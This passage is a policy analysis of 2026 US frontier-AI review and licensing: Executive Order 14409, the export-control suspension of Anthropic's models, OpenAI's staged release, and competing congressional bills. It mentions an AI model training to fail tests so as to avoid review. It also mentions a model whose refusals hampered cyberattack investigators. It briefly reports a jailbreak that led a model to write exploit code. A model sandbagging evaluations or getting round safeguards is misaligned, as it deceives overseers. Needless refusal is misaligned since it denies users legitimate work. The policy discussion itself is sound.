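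China clears general-purpose chatbots before public use, so approval does not strictly require a system to have a fixed use. China instead fixes the list of unacceptable answers. An examiner can decide whether an answer promotes separatism without knowing why the user asked, and can judge a thousand answers in a few days. A pass rate over a list of single questions would not establish whether a model could help a determined group carry out an attack, because that depends on the tools the group has, how long it keeps trying and what its members already know.

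## United States review of frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump set up a review of frontier models by signing Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The review concentrates on models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, a danger that China's filing tests leave out. Developers can choose whether to take part. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports against two models that the American company Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers worldwide.

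### What Executive Order 14409 says

Section 3 of the White House's 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design the review. The Treasury shares the work with the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks.

These agencies must develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks. One test might involve finding an unknown flaw in a bank's software and writing code to exploit it. A model is a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold, which the director of the NSA sets after consulting other officials. The order does not specify who decides whether a particular model exceeds the threshold, but Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reads the text as giving the director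 the final decision. A model's ability to help with biological weapons, or any other danger unrelated to cyberattacks, does not count towards the threshold.

The agencies must also design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", with protection for trade secrets;
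- choose those partners together with the government.

A trusted partner might be an electricity company or a bank. The order says that early access should strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so the aim seems to be to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get a model equally good at finding them.

Under the order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before its release to the trusted partners. Several accounts, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* and one by Mondaq, instead describe the 30 days as running up to public release. If the partners are due to receive a model on 31 March, the government can have it from 1 March, but the public might get it in April or in September, because the order sets no interval between the two releases. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional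 Research Service briefing for Congress, describes the period correctly.

The thirtieth day is not a deadline for a decision, and the order does not specify what happens if the tests are unfinished or the results are alarming. It also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue over a 45-day review.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Officials cannot cite section 3 as their authority for a licence, but they can still use other laws, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had, including export controls. The disclaimer is therefore narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

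### How Anthropic lost and regained permission

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, which blocked most cybersecurity work. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations for defensive use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that before launch, the company, the US government, British officials and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards.

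At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

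The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave an attacker nothing new. The company tried the same task on eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

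The government took the jailbreak more seriously. Officials said it gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic has given the most detailed public account, but it had an interest in making the fault look small. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether the order was proportionate.

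The models returned in stages.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Commerce allows access for listed organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to a set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

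The letter of 26 June covered the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. To restore access to Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks a larger number of harmless requests, so some routine coding and debugging tasks go to an older model.

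When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change. In effect, Anthropic accepted continuing conditions on models it had first released without needing a licence.

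De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) calls this a 19-day shutdown, while Thomas and colleagues say it lasted less than three weeks. The controls were in force for 18 days, and Fable came back a day after they ended. The organisations on the Mythos list received permission after 14 days.

This was a suspension after release followed by approval to return, rather than approval before first use. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A robotaxi company that California suspends can demand a hearing within 21 days, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order.

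### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which it sends to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler said these letters do not need their formal approval (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter cited two legal grounds. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other allows controls on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

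A more basic difficulty is that someone who uses Fable over the internet sends questions and gets answers but never receives the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology. A bill in Congress would extend the bureau's authority to remote access, which suggests that current law does not cover it.

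Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might reply. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Commerce might therefore argue that access gives away the technology. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished computer program is not an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out how it was written. The essay concludes that the legal basis is novel and uncertain.

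On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer whose employees in Canada had lost access to Fable, asked a federal court to set the order aside. If courts accept the argument that remote access is not an export, the government will lose much of its power over models that foreigners use through a developer's servers. It will probably keep more control over transfers of weights, because the recipient has the model itself.

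### The limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly reopened Mythos, OpenAI announced three models under the name GPT-5.6. It had already shown the government what they could do. At the government's request, it first released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. There were 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the government had to clear customers before they could use the strongest model, Sol. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July.

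Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI delayed the public release of a new model, GPT-5.6, in response to a request, without a published order. Its case is therefore the closer of the two to approval before public use. The 30 days may also be a poor guide to a developer's launch date, since the public waited another 13 days after the partners had the model.

OpenAI objected that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and businesses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he did not like the government "picking the customers". Choosing customers goes beyond testing whether a model is dangerous, because it also decides which companies get to use the model first. If one security firm is on the list and its competitor is not, only the first can offer clients the new model's help. Restricting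 access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model while testing continues, but the criteria for deciding who gets access do not need to be secret.

When reporters said the government had approved the public launch, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release a model. Techopedia repeats an unconfirmed report that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing GPT-5.6 publicly without approval. Even without such a call, OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose access to its best models, and may have thought it too risky to refuse the request even if it was legally free to do so.

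### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government was already testing models before the order, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under earlier agreements with the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements do not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

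They also do not require a developer to wait for a favourable result. CAISI tested Fable's old and new safeguards during the suspension and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their research. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to work towards a voluntary industry standard.

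CAISI also has a part in enforcement. When a member of Congress asked whether the export control bureau had analysed Fable's risks itself, Kessler said this was CAISI's job. A developer that volunteers its model for testing may therefore supply the evidence for an order against it. This could make some companies less willing to cooperate, in which case officials would have to rely more on outside reports such as Amazon's.

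De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, customers and independent researchers lost a way to check developers' claims about their safeguards, just as the government's tests began to matter more.

### The unpublished framework

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that two days later an official confirmed the framework was final and said the White House would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it.

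Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the companies due to hear about the framework at the meeting on 4 August. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. If so, the handling of GPT-5.6 is the best public guide to how it works, but one release cannot show what the government does when a developer disagrees or a model performs badly.

In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, they argued that secrecy favours the largest developers (Stan, 2026, *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the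 framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

No publication had been found by early December. On 3 December the White House announced dates under a separate voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These commitments concern how the companies supervise their models and do not specify the threshold for a covered model or how the government chooses trusted partners.

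### Open-weight models

Executive Order 14409 does not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. Developers of open models were mostly absent from the discussions of the framework, according to Stan, so they may not know whether it has special rules for them.

A review of up to 30 days could work for an open-weight model if it took place before publication. The government could run the benchmark, and trusted partners could repair their systems before everyone else had the weights. After publication, an order like the one of 12 June would achieve much less, because nobody could recall the copies. The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, as the Harvard essay points out. The government's best chance to act would therefore be before publication, when the review is voluntary.

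The review may also miss capable foreign models. Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report. A Chinese developer is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and Ropes & Gray expects that developers elsewhere may worry about how their governments would react. If similar capabilities are available from abroad, delaying an American model protects the public less, though it could still be worthwhile if the model is well ahead of its competitors.

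### Is this licensing in practice?

The order does not require developers to submit their models and sets no penalty for refusing. A week after Trump signed it, Anthropic released Fable without obtaining a licence. The White House's position that developers decide when to release their models accurately describes the order.

The export letter of 12 June, by contrast, explicitly imposed a licence requirement. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary route. Such a statement from an official who can restrict a company's product makes voluntary review look much less voluntary. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which further partners should receive Mythos, although it no longer needed a licence. Conner calls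 the result a "de facto" licensing system.

That description fits the largest American developers better than the rest of the industry. There are only two public examples, both from the same month, and neither company tested the threat by refusing to comply. A court ruling against the export order would weaken the threat, while a new law on remote access could strengthen it. Ropes & Gray suggests that the framework could also become harder to avoid even without an order. If most large developers take part, customers and courts may start to treat participation as part of reasonable care, which could put companies that stay out at a disadvantage.

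The government has good reasons to keep some of the review secret. Developers could train their models to fail tests they knew in advance, and detailed results could show criminals or foreign intelligence services which weaknesses a model can exploit. But, as De Mooy points out, export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. The government could publish some details of its review without helping developers cheat. It could announce that it reviews any model able to break into a simulated company network without human help, but keep the design of the network secret. It could also publish the maximum length of a review, the possible outcomes and a route of appeal.

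Secrecy about the procedure also gives the companies that attended the briefings an advantage, because they can prepare the right evidence and allow time for the review. A smaller company with a model near the threshold has to decide whether to take part without being able to read about the process, and cannot tell investors how long the review might delay its launch. Briefing the largest developers first was reasonable, since they are the most likely to build covered models, but that does not explain why other developers still could not read the framework in October.

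The lack of published rules hurts large developers too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A company with a permit to build a radio station knows the limited grounds on which the FCC can refuse it a licence, but the order gives no such assurance to a frontier developer that completes the voluntary review. The Commerce Department restricted Fable three days after its release, although Anthropic had worked with government testers for weeks before releasing it.

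## Which models a licensing law would cover and who would decide

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026, so the government still relied on its voluntary review and on export powers meant for other purposes. Senators, House members and Anthropic have all proposed firmer rules. Some proposals would stop a developer from releasing a model until it had met federal requirements, while others would allow the release unless the government intervened. Either kind of law would have to define the models it covered.

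### Choosing which models to cover

Four of the five main proposals rely at least partly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it as:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from) takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold in three of the proposals. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so a compute threshold suits a permit for a training run.

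But the compute used to train a model doesn't measure how dangerous it is. Training methods keep improving, so next year's model may match this year's with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. A developer can also use distillation to train a small model on a large one's answers, and may then count only the small model's training. Compute thresholds also leave out the computation a finished model does when it works on a problem for hours, which can greatly improve its results.

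Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer must count any later training as part of the original run, so it cannot split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in two and treat each half as a separate model. The wording does not make clear whether a small company that briefly retrains someone else's very large model becomes a frontier developer. Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though better training methods would be a reason to lower it.

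A capability trigger, like the one in Executive Order 14409, addresses the danger directly. It would cover any model that could hack a bank, however efficient, and leave out even enormous models that could not. But the model has to be tested before anyone knows whether the law applies, which is too late to decide whether training it needs a permit. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, since a model that fails on its own may succeed with better software tools. A developer that wanted to avoid review could run weak tests or train the model to do badly on them.

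Several proposals use revenue and research spending to spare small companies. The FRONTIER Act places heavier duties on a "large" developer, which must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. The bill counts affiliates together, so a company could not avoid these duties by splitting into subsidiaries. But a start-up that had spent $3 billion without selling anything would not count as large, however capable its model. The framework Anthropic published in June avoids this gap. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with either over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in research spending. It would still not cover a small laboratory that trained dangerous models cheaply.

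Defining a law's coverage by intended use works for recruitment software and for specialised models, such as one that designs proteins. It works less well for chatbots, which may help with cyberattacks without being designed to. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), introduced by a group led by the Republican Mitt Romney, would cover general-purpose models as well as those designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or cyber tasks. It would cover either kind only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, so a specialised biology model trained with a hundredth of that would be exempt. Without the compute requirement, the law would depend heavily on how developers described their products.

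The most workable arrangement is probably to test every model above a fairly low compute threshold and use the results to decide which need a full review. The regulator would also need a way to find developers that didn't come forward. The Romney bill would make data centre owners report any facility capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Such a facility could perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed, or in a month at 40% of that speed, which is closer to what training runs achieve.

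### Five proposals

The Romney bill comes closest to the way the FDA treats a new drug. A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation, and a developer would run it and submit the results. The office could then review the model and prohibit its release. A developer that knowingly released a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says it would require developers to submit their most powerful models for testing by the Energy Department before release. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. But Chemical Facility Security News' *Review*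 (2025) points out that the bill gives the department no power to regulate the models or their developers. The bill makes testing compulsory and leaves Congress to decide later what oversight should follow.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers would have to publish information about their models and report serious incidents. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

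Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline instead of a bill on 7 October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. In *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026), Crowell & Moring interprets the outline as barring a model's release until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the Cato Institute likes the plan's use of NIST standards because they are usually voluntary. They would become mandatory if Congress made them a condition of release.

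Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could suspend a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The risk from the model would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

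| Proposal | Trigger | Who could stop a model | Time limit | If time runs out | What they must show | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney group | 10²⁶ operations and type of model | Commerce under secretary | 90 days for a review | No rule | Poorly controlled biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk | To the Commerce Secretary |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | 10²⁶ operations | Nobody, if the developer complies with testing | No verdict to wait for | Does not arise | Failure to comply | No refusal to appeal against |
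| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties by company size | Commerce Secretary | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | The order lapses | Imminent catastrophic risk | Department hearing, then federal court |
| Cantwell outline | Potential for catastrophic harm | Independent auditors | None reported | None reported | Developer must meet federal safeguards | None reported |
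| Anthropic draft | In the June framework, 10²⁵ operations and company size | Federal judge | None reported | The model stays available | Imminent risk above the damage or casualty threshold | None reported |

### Where they stood in December 2026

The Romney bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not left its first committee by June 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

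Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would reportedly require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so Cantwell could become chair of the Commerce Committee. They hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. A law before 2029 would therefore need either his agreement or enough Republican votes to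 override a veto.

### Who has to prove what

If the evidence about a model's cyber abilities is inconclusive, approval regulation makes the developer wait to release it until the developer can produce better evidence. Anthropic's draft instead requires the government to produce the evidence and lets the public use the model in the meantime. The government would start at a disadvantage with a new model, because the developer holds most of the knowledge about it.

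The same choice determines what happens when officials run out of time. If 20 models were due for release in a year and officials could examine only 15, an approval law would hold back the other five, which might be harmless, while a law that required a court order to block a release would allow their release without government examination.

The Romney bill is less strict than it first appears, because the under secretary "may" review a model after receiving the developer's notice but does not have to. A developer must not release a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but the bill does not explicitly require it to wait during a review. The Commerce Secretary could issue regulations on timing, which might add a waiting period. Without one, a developer could argue that it had met its duties once it had tested the model and submitted the results.

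The standard in Anthropic's draft would be hard for the government to meet. The reported wording does not specify how likely the harm has to be. A 1% chance of a cyberattack costing $200 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, but a judge might not call that an imminent risk. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), no AI incident disclosed by then had caused damage or deaths on that scale. Judging by the public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, the government would probably have failed to get an order against Fable in June.

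Anthropic has an interest in making suspension difficult, but on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department acted against its models, it asked Congress to give the government power to block dangerous releases. The June framework listed AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth category of catastrophic risk, but the draft bill's reported grounds for blocking a model do not include it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

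The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, before any hearing, if the Secretary made a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. The developer could not challenge the order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could therefore last 45 days without a judge considering the evidence, whereas the June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days.

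In court, the developer would have to show that a final order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually give agencies considerable latitude on these questions, especially when the evidence is technical. The government would find it much easier to defend an order it had already issued than to persuade a judge to issue one, as Anthropic's draft would require.

The FRONTIER Act would forbid any other federal action, even by the president, that restricts a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would also prevent other agencies from suspending a model. These clauses would make it harder to repeat the June export letter, though officials could argue that such a letter had a different basis, such as the risk of a foreign military obtaining a model.

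Neither proposal deals well with open weights, which nobody can withdraw after release. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer publish its risk report on the day it releases a model. The Romney bill at least counts releasing an open model as deployment, so the developer would have to test the model and notify the office first.

American merger law offers a middle course. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but they must go to court to stop the merger. A similar AI law would require developers to submit a model before release and give officials a month to examine it and seek a court order blocking its release. If officials did nothing, the release could go ahead. The government would bear the burden of proof, but it would have the evidence before the release.

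### A month's delay when the lead changes every seven weeks

Uneven review delays matter more to competition than the length of the review. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2026 that the lead among frontier models changed hands about every seven weeks. If only one company faced a 30-day review, it could lose 60% of its model's time in the lead. If every company faced the same review, their order would stay the same, but customers would get each new model a month later.

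A longer process would be harder to defend. The Romney bill's 90 days start when the under secretary accepts the developer's notice, not when the developer sends it. If the office then prohibited the model, an appeal to the Commerce Secretary could take another 90 days. With a few days to notify the developer before the appeal, the decision could take more than six months, and the lead might have changed hands three times by then.

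Staffing would affect how often a regulator missed its deadlines. If four developers each released a covered model every ten weeks, officials would receive about 21 a year. They would be reviewing an average of 1.7 at once if each review took 30 days (21 × 30 ÷ 365), and about five if each took 90 days. The Romney bill would let the new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on pay and appointment, and eight agencies would have to lend it at least one employee each. Fifty specialists could staff five simultaneous reviews with ten people each. That seems feasible, but developers tend to release models in clusters, and the office would also have to investigate incidents and update its tests.

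The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money, but the Energy Department already employs weapons scientists at its national laboratories. At a Senate hearing, Cantwell called for these experts to lead testing, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University told her that government biologists and nuclear specialists could help identify threats before release. These specialists know more about weapons than most AI companies do, but the laboratories would have to take them off other work or hire more.

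The Romney bill authorises $50 million for the new office and sets no application fee. If the office spent all of that on 21 reviews, each would cost about $2.4 million. A developer spending $1 billion on a training run could easily pay a fee of that size, but a university or a small company with an unusually efficient model might not. Fees could rise with the developer's revenue, and a small applicant could pay nothing.

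The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992 and in return commits to targets for review times. Fees let a regulator hire more staff when applications increase, but they can also make it reluctant to upset the companies that pay them. Requiring companies to pay whether or not their applications are approved would remove the most direct incentive to approve. Congress could also send the money to the Treasury and set the regulator's budget separately, but then staff numbers would not automatically keep up with demand.

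### State laws that require disclosure or audits

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier developers, but none of the three requires a licence to release a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents this as a way to learn about risks before committing to stricter rules. State officials can check the companies' claims and receive reports of serious incidents, but developers don't have to wait for the officials' conclusions before releasing a model.

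New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Illinois went further in SB 315, which requires an outside auditor to check whether a developer follows its own safety commitments. Faegre Drinker calls this the first such requirement in the country. The audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company that promised very little might pass easily.

The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three laws as examples of those the original FRONTIER Act was meant to override. The bill would also prevent states from requiring approval or certification for catastrophic risk before a model is released. If Congress passed it in that form, no state could introduce its own licence while the federal government had none. Trahan's revised version would reportedly override only state laws that were less strict.

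Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws. In June the company opposed this unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that most Democrats resist weakening state safeguards, while industry groups complain about rules that differ between states.

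### Too much power, or the wrong scope

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, objects that a licensing agency would concentrate too much power in the government and that its remit could become too broad. He prefers to rely on transparency duties, which his own draft statute applies only to the largest developers, and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies a licensing law would regulate.

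The government's treatment of Anthropic makes the first part of his objection hard to dismiss. Early in 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a "supply chain risk". Tech Policy Press reported that Anthropic sued, claiming among other things that Hegseth had violated its rights to free speech and due process. An official with a grievance against a developer could do far more damage by refusing to license its next model.

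But officials can also pressure developers without a licensing law, as they did in June. A statute could narrow that power by requiring officials to publish their reasons, meet deadlines and defend their decisions before a judge. By that measure, Anthropic's draft protects developers well, but the Romney bill protects them poorly because they would have to appeal to the head of the department that ruled against them.

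A law can also limit the subjects that officials consider. The Romney bill would bar the office from requiring tests for anything except biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber risks, so officials could not demand tests for political bias, for example. Congress could add to the list later, but it would have to do so openly. Lawsuits are a weaker substitute for licensing when the harm is catastrophic, because the damage could exceed everything the company owned.

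### Capture and the protection of incumbents

A regulator can become too close to the companies it supervises, a problem known as regulatory capture. Regulators of frontier AI are especially vulnerable because few people understand the models well enough to judge them. One person who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third for the State of California. Such moves spread expertise, but a reviewer who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to refuse its model a licence.

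Developers also try to shape the rules. According to Fortune (2026), in April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would exempt frontier developers from liability for certain disasters, including those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, and Anthropic opposed it. Their disagreement makes a single industry position less likely to prevail, but both companies can afford far more lobbying than a new competitor or the public.

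Private assessors might be even easier to capture than officials, because the developers hire them. Anthropic's draft would forbid payments tied to the result of an assessment, but an assessor might still worry about losing a client. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would have to prove their independence from the AI industry and could lose their licences if models they had verified proved too dangerous. But the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct, so victims could rarely sue an assessor who had merely been careless.

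The standard these assessors apply also leaves a lot to judgement. Under the bill, a developer has done enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an assessor expected $50 billion in benefits and a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass. An assessor that wanted to please its client could pass a model just by overestimating its benefits.

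Licensing could also protect established developers from competition, because the largest companies can spread the cost of lawyers and safety staff over far more customers. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its heavier duties apply only to companies that spend heavily on AI, as Scott Franklin, one of its Republican sponsors, argued in a statement published by the Office of Representative Obernolte. This is a good answer for start-ups that use other companies' models, but a challenger training its own frontier model would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

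Foreign developers might gain as well. In August a group of senators warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if they feared that a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American ones. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) also mentions a frontier model whose refusals made it less useful to people investigating cyberattacks. Clear rules would reduce the fear of a sudden cutoff, but a strict licensing law could still push some customers to foreign models if it delayed American models much longer than their rivals.

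### Would a licence restrict free speech?

American courts are especially reluctant to accept prior restraint, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing unlawful publication afterwards. Developers could argue that a computer program is a form of speech and that requiring a licence to release a model is therefore a prior restraint.

The case *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* gives them some support. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, objected to needing an export licence before he could publish it. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges agreed that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The decision is not binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they ruled. In 2001 another appeals court accepted in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*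 that code is speech, but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs because the order was aimed at what the program did.

Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody can read a trillion weights that way, so weights seem more like a machine than an essay. The free-speech objection to licensing is stronger if a regulator judges the opinions in a model's answers. An American agency probably could not copy China's test for separatist content, but it could more easily defend testing whether a model can break into a simulated power station.

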